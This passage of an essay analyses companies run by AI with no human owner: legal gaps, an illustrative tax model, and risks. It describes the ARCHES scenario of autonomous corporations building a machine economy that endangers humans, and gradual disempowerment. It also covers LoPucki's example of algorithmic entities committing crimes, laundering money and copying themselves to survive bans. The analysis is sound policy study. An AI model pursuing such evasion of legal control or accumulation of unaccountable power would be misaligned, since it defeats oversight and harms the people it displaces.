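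He opposes automatic government ownership because officials would still have to capture the system, and would have less reason to hurry if nobody else could capture it first. This is a good argument about encrypted software, but it is much weaker for money in a bank because a court can order the bank to hand it over.

The greater danger is that hackers would claim that other people's systems had no owner. An owner who used encryption to protect her business might look untraceable. Under the law of mislaid property, a restaurant that finds a wallet must keep it for a reasonable time in case the customer returns. A similar waiting period, with public notice, would give owners of AI systems a chance to come forward.

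Fagan's rules would not supply a human owner for Bayern's company. The founder transfers the software to the LLC before leaving, so the software has a traceable owner, and under the rule of accession the LLC also owns whatever the software produces. Fagan overstates the law when he writes that it requires natural persons at the top of ownership chains, since charities have no owners. He also describes the LLC as the surest route to an entity without managers, so his account allows software to belong to a company that has no owner.

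### Which questions the rules answer

| Approach | Who receives the residual | Who decides | Who can amend or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial-ownership rules | Names large owners, if there are any | Names people in control, or else a manager | Names someone only if that power amounts to control |
| Human-director rules | No answer | A human director, at least formally | No answer |
| AI personhood bans | Rules out the AI system, without requiring a human | No answer, except in bills like Ohio's | No answer |
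| A-corp | Identified human owners | AI managers | The human owners, within the law |
| Brensing's two companies | The stated purpose, unless the controller changes the articles | An AI system, subject to a human veto | The person who controls the holding company |
| Fagan's rules for untraceable AI | The first person or company to take control | The new owner | The new owner |

Only the A-corp requires a human residual claimant. A law extending that requirement to every vehicle would be very hard to write, because it would abolish charities. Legislators could exempt charities, but a founder who wanted an ownerless business could then try to give it a charitable purpose.

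Requiring human control would be easier, and nearly all charities, foundations and companies already have it. A state could start by dissolving any LLC that goes 90 days without a member, regardless of its operating agreement. This would block Bayern's four-step method but not his pair of LLCs that are each other's members. To block both, the state would have to require every LLC to have at least one human member or manager, or an owner that ultimately has human managers. An LLC owned by a charity would pass this test.

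## What people would lose

If vehicles without human beneficiaries came to own half or more of all business capital, people might suffer because nobody had a claim to the money, because programs made the decisions, or because too much wealth was in too few hands. Each of these problems can occur without the others. A Danish industrial foundation has human directors but no human residual claimant. Mike's software-run pizza place has a human residual claimant, but software makes the decisions. A billionaire's holding company can concentrate wealth even with a human owner and human managers.

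### Dividends, wages and taxes

Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year after replacing its worn-out equipment. Workers earn $600 billion, and companies make $400 billion in profit. Companies with human owners pay out half their profit and reinvest the rest, while ownerless vehicles reinvest everything. The only tax in the table is a new one on the vehicles' profits, and the government hands out the revenue as grants.

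| $ billion a year | People own all capital | Vehicles own half, no tax | Vehicles own half, 50% tax on their profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Dividends to people | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Grants to people | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **People's cash income** | **800** | **700** | **800** |
| Reinvested by companies that people own | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinvested by ownerless vehicles | 0 | 200 | 100 |

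Without the tax, people lose $100 billion of dividends, an eighth of their cash income. They also lose about $100 billion a year in capital gains, because half the capital that used to grow on their behalf now belongs to the vehicles.

The tax replaces all the lost dividends, but not the lost capital gains. It also leaves the vehicles with no more to reinvest than companies owned by people have, so the vehicles' share of the country's capital stops growing. A 100% tax would replace the capital gains too, but it would leave the vehicles nothing to expand with.

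Most people would gain under the 50% tax because share ownership is unequal. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of household-held shares. If this country has 20 million people and the same pattern, the richest 2 million lose $45,000 each in dividends and get a $5,000 grant. The other 18 million lose about $560 each and get the same grant. Someone who owns no shares is not directly affected by whether a company's profit goes to a billionaire or stays in a vehicle.

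The loss also depends on how the vehicles got their assets. If they bought shares at a fair price, the sellers have already been paid, and the loss falls on the children who would have inherited the shares.

Vehicles that reinvest everything might return some of the money indirectly. In the untaxed case, total investment rises from $200 billion to $300 billion a year. If the extra $100 billion earns 5%, output grows by $5 billion, and some of that reaches workers as higher wages as long as companies need their labor. A vehicle with no shareholders could also charge less. A supermarket with sales of $10 billion and a profit of $300 million could cut its prices by 3%. But a vehicle programmed to grow as fast as possible would charge whatever its competitors charge.

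The tax becomes far more important if machines replace most workers. If wages fall to $50 billion of the same $1,000 billion, and vehicles own 90% of the capital, the vehicles make $855 billion in profit. People are left with $145 billion from wages and their own companies. A 50% tax on the vehicles would give people about $428 billion more, but they would then depend on the government for three-quarters of their income.

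Arbel and colleagues favour taxing AI-run companies, although the companies they propose would have human owners. They suggest taxes might discourage AI managers less than people, since an AI may have no interest in leisure. The government could give the revenue to workers who lose their jobs or to everyone. They may be right about effort, but a tax on profits can also discourage investment or drive a company abroad. A government would probably have to tax profits from sales within its borders, wherever the company was registered.

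People would lose dividends and capital gains directly because there would be no human beneficiaries. They would lose wages because of automation, which would reduce wages just as much if every machine had a human owner.

### An economy that needs nothing from people

Losing income is much more dangerous if people can no longer buy what they need to live. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe how companies run by machines could bring this about:

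1. Idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or more transparent.
2. Other autonomous corporations go into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the first group.
3. Together they can maintain and expand their economy without people, who therefore have nothing left to bargain with.
4. The machine economy consumes resources or produces waste on a scale that endangers human life.

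Critch and Krueger call a technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. They expect such changes to be hazardous by default because humans can live only in a narrow range of conditions. The leading corporations might agree to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection, but would no longer get anything in return. No one would be responsible for making the machine economy safe, because no one would have decided to create it as a whole.

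The scenario is a warning, not a forecast. Critch and Krueger say an economy would be bleak if machines did most of the trading and consuming, but they do not think it would threaten human survival as long as the machines still needed people.

No group of companies is close to that kind of independence. Luna's shop in San Francisco needs attendants to fill its shelves, and the computers that Luna runs on depend on people working in mines, chip factories and power stations. The scenario requires nearly the same degree of automation as Pueyo's argument about companies that outgrow their rivals.

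It also assumes that people have lost their purchasing power, which depends on who owns the corporations. Critch and Krueger do not specify the owners, since "autonomous" describes how a corporation makes decisions, not who gets its profits. A machine-run company might offer $5,000 a year to put solar panels on a field that grows $2,000 worth of wheat a year. People who own the machine economy could use its profits to pay $6,000 for the wheat. People with no wages and no shares could not pay even $2,000. In this case the lack of human beneficiaries does serious harm, because dividends would have let people keep buying food after they lost their wages.

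The scenario also requires governments to fail. A company can rent the field only if the law protects property, and the same law allows a farmer to refuse to rent it out. A government could reserve farmland or tax the solar panels to pay for food. Either courts would have to keep enforcing the companies' contracts after environmental law had collapsed, or the companies would have to be powerful enough to ignore both the courts and environmental law.

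Human ownership is less help against pollution. Pollution harms shareholders too, but each of them gets the whole dividend on her shares and suffers only a tiny part of the damage. Companies with human owners have polluted heavily for this reason. The environmental danger in the scenario comes from the size of the machine economy and the lack of regulation, so giving its corporations human shareholders would not remove it.

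Critch and Krueger want new forms of coordination that would keep people economically relevant. Tax-funded grants would partly achieve this by making people customers again, but the machine economy would still not need their work, and the grants would last only as long as governments kept paying them.

### Whether governments would still need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues doubt that governments would keep looking after people they did not need. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People in those roles can strike, leave or refuse an order. If AI systems do the work instead, institutions can neglect people with far fewer consequences.

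In this account, no AI system has to seize power or intend harm. A ministry that automates its benefits office saves money, so the next ministry does the same, and each decision looks sensible at the time. The effects can reinforce one another. A company that earns its money from machines can lobby for looser rules that let it replace more people and earn more.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with states that depend on revenue from oil and other natural resources. A government funded by oil has less reason to keep taxpayers content. In the highly automated example, the government collects hundreds of billions of dollars in tax from ownerless vehicles and very little from workers. The tax would replace people's income, but it would also put the government in a similar position to an oil state.

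If a few families owned the machines, the government would depend on those families, and most people would be no better off. If ordinary people held the shares, the government would have to raise much of its money from them. The political danger therefore comes mainly from automation and concentrated wealth. Having no human beneficiaries adds to that danger by removing one way of spreading the wealth.

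History gives some reasons to doubt that governments would neglect people they no longer needed. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, but they receive a large part of public spending, and an obvious reason is that they vote. However, their governments still need their children's work and taxes, and no democracy has yet had to function when it needed hardly any of its people.

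Arbel and colleagues respond to the charge that their AI-run companies would speed up disempowerment by asking, "Compared to what?" Someone will receive the profits from automation, and Arbel and colleagues see a good chance that, without reform, it will be a few AI companies. They also point out that people would keep the right to vote and to regulate. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an AI-run company grow only if it had a good record. They could also require developers to train AI systems in different ways, so that the systems don't all end up with the same goals.

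These are useful powers, and a government that acted early could use all of them. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes will come to matter less, so replying that people will still be able to vote is not enough. An election result matters because officials, police and soldiers carry it out. If AI systems held those jobs, the effect of an election would depend largely on whose instructions they followed.

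A more technical reply draws on *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that people with loyal AI systems can copy whatever an unfriendly AI system does to gain influence, and so should be able to keep roughly the share of influence they started with. Christiano examined ways this could fail. Ownerless vehicles create a particular difficulty for the assumption, because someone who starts with no capital cannot copy an investor's strategy.

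Vehicles could also spend money on politics. LoPucki includes campaign spending among the rights of an algorithmic entity, and he considers that such entities might oppose reform. Bayern (2021), in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’*, replies that legal persons do not all have the same rights, since companies cannot marry, for example, and two people cannot merge.

In Bayern's view, the law could let a memberless company own a warehouse without letting it pay for political advertisements. In the United States, the courts would have to allow that restriction, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that the Constitution protects independent political spending by companies. They would have some basis for an exception, since the ruling described companies as associations of citizens, and a company with no members is hard to describe that way. But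 an exception would not affect a billionaire, who could spend the same amount and would also have personal interests to advance.

### Crime and punishment

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to prosper "first and most" in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because that is where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A program that holds people's files to ransom can collect bitcoin without a company, but it cannot lease an office or open a bank account. It could pretend to be a person, but someone might discover that the person did not exist. A company would give it a lawful identity, which it could use to launder the money and do ordinary business. LoPucki also borrows another writer's example of a service that matches customers with hired killers.

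Bayern argued in 2015 that a memberless company would add little to the danger, since an AI system can do most of the same things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki answers that a program might do things that even a criminal accomplice would refuse to do, and that the police could arrest the accomplice but not the program.

A program can also copy itself. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions are considering a ban on algorithmic entities, and each has a 90% chance of adopting it. If an entity registered a copy in each jurisdiction, one copy would survive on average. If the decisions were independent, at least one copy would have about a 65% chance of surviving. But the jurisdictions that adopted the ban could forbid their banks and businesses to deal with any surviving copy.

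Founders might escape punishment too. A founder could tell a program to make as much money as possible, then transfer the program to a company and give up control. If it later organised a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she had intended one. LoPucki thinks they might only be able to charge her with the lesser offence of launching it recklessly.

He claims that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, though he accepts that people might deter it from particular ways of pursuing them. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect AI managers to avoid losing money to fines. They also think AI-run companies that profited from trade would have a reason to help stop another AI-run company that threatened it.

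How well fines deter a vehicle depends on how much it has to lose. Suppose a crime earns $1 million but carries a 50% risk of a $3 million fine, for an expected fine of $1.5 million. A vehicle with $10 million would lose money on such crimes on average, but one with only $100,000 would profit because it can't pay more than it has. LoPucki's fear is more convincing for small shell companies than for vehicles that own half the economy, although a rich vehicle could commit its crimes through a poor subsidiary, as human owners sometimes do.

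### Companies with nobody to answer for them

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to companies that no person answers for. Some countries treat rivers or gods as legal persons, but humans make the decisions for them, as they do for ordinary companies. An AI system could make a company's decisions itself. A court could then fine the company, but there might be nobody to question, dismiss or imprison.

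Regulators usually assume that they can identify whoever is responsible, hold that person or company to account, and enforce the law within their own territory. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* warns that autonomous organisations undermine all three assumptions, especially if they operate under pseudonyms. The warning applies more strongly to an unregistered DAO than to an LLC with a bank account and a warehouse, because a court can reach the LLC.

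In *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern blames science fiction for much of the fear of these companies. He thinks a malicious AI system is unlikely to take over the world by buying houses, and he "can think of worse things" than automating landlords. He accepts that widespread use of such companies would create new problems for the legal system. In his earlier reply to Scherer, he pointed out that ordinary LLCs have helped people hide their ownership of expensive property, but that nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd.

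Bayern is right that most legal remedies against companies would still work, but he gives too little weight to penalties that work only on people, such as prison and disgrace.

The house-buying example also understates how large the problem could be. One house owned by a robot's company is harmless, but a company of this kind that owned 100,000 houses in one city could push up rents. A human landlord with as many houses could do the same, so the danger in that case is the concentration of property.

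Harari's objection is to machine managers and has little to do with beneficiaries. The directors of a Danish foundation are accountable for their decisions even though nobody is entitled to its profits. Giving a company shareholders would not fully answer the objection, since shareholders have limited liability and may know little about how the company's software reached a decision.

### The same harms with human owners

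Foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, yet the country has avoided these harms and remained a rich democracy with high wages and generous public services. But those companies still needed human workers and had human boards. Denmark's experience therefore shows that a missing beneficiary need not do much damage while people still have wages, votes and seats on the board, but we can't infer from it what would happen if they lost those as well.

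AI-run companies could also harm people while making their human owners rich. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) describes an "algorithmic corporation" that has no staff and pursues shareholder value as ruthlessly as it can. Davis, a professor of business and sociology at the University of Michigan, thinks most of the methods needed for such a company already exist. By his figures, DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million delivery drivers who are not employees. On such platforms, software largely handles the hiring, pay and dismissal of these workers.

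Davis also cites a report on American apps that let nurses bid against one another for hospital shifts. One nurse, trying to win a shift, lowered her hourly rate until it was well below a living wage. In another study, 40 volunteers ordered the same groceries from the same shops at the same time through Instacart, and the app showed them different prices. Instacart said the differences came from short, randomised tests.

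Davis expects AI agents to take this much further by working out the lowest wage each worker will accept and the highest price each customer will pay. Suppose a passenger pays $22 for a taxi ride, the driver gets $14, and the platform keeps $8. The passenger would have paid up to $30, and the driver would have accepted $10. A platform that knew both limits could keep $20. The extra $12 would go to shareholders, or stay in the platform's treasury if it had none, but in both cases the passenger would lose $8 and the driver $4.

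Davis proposes labour laws that treat more of these workers as employees, and competition and consumer laws that limit price discrimination. He also wants companies to disclose their owners and directors, so that "non-human entities are not eligible to be proprietors". Taken literally, that rule would stop a foundation from owning a company. It wouldn't help the taxi driver, because his platform could comply by naming a human owner and still pay him $10, whereas a minimum fare would raise his pay whoever owned the platform.
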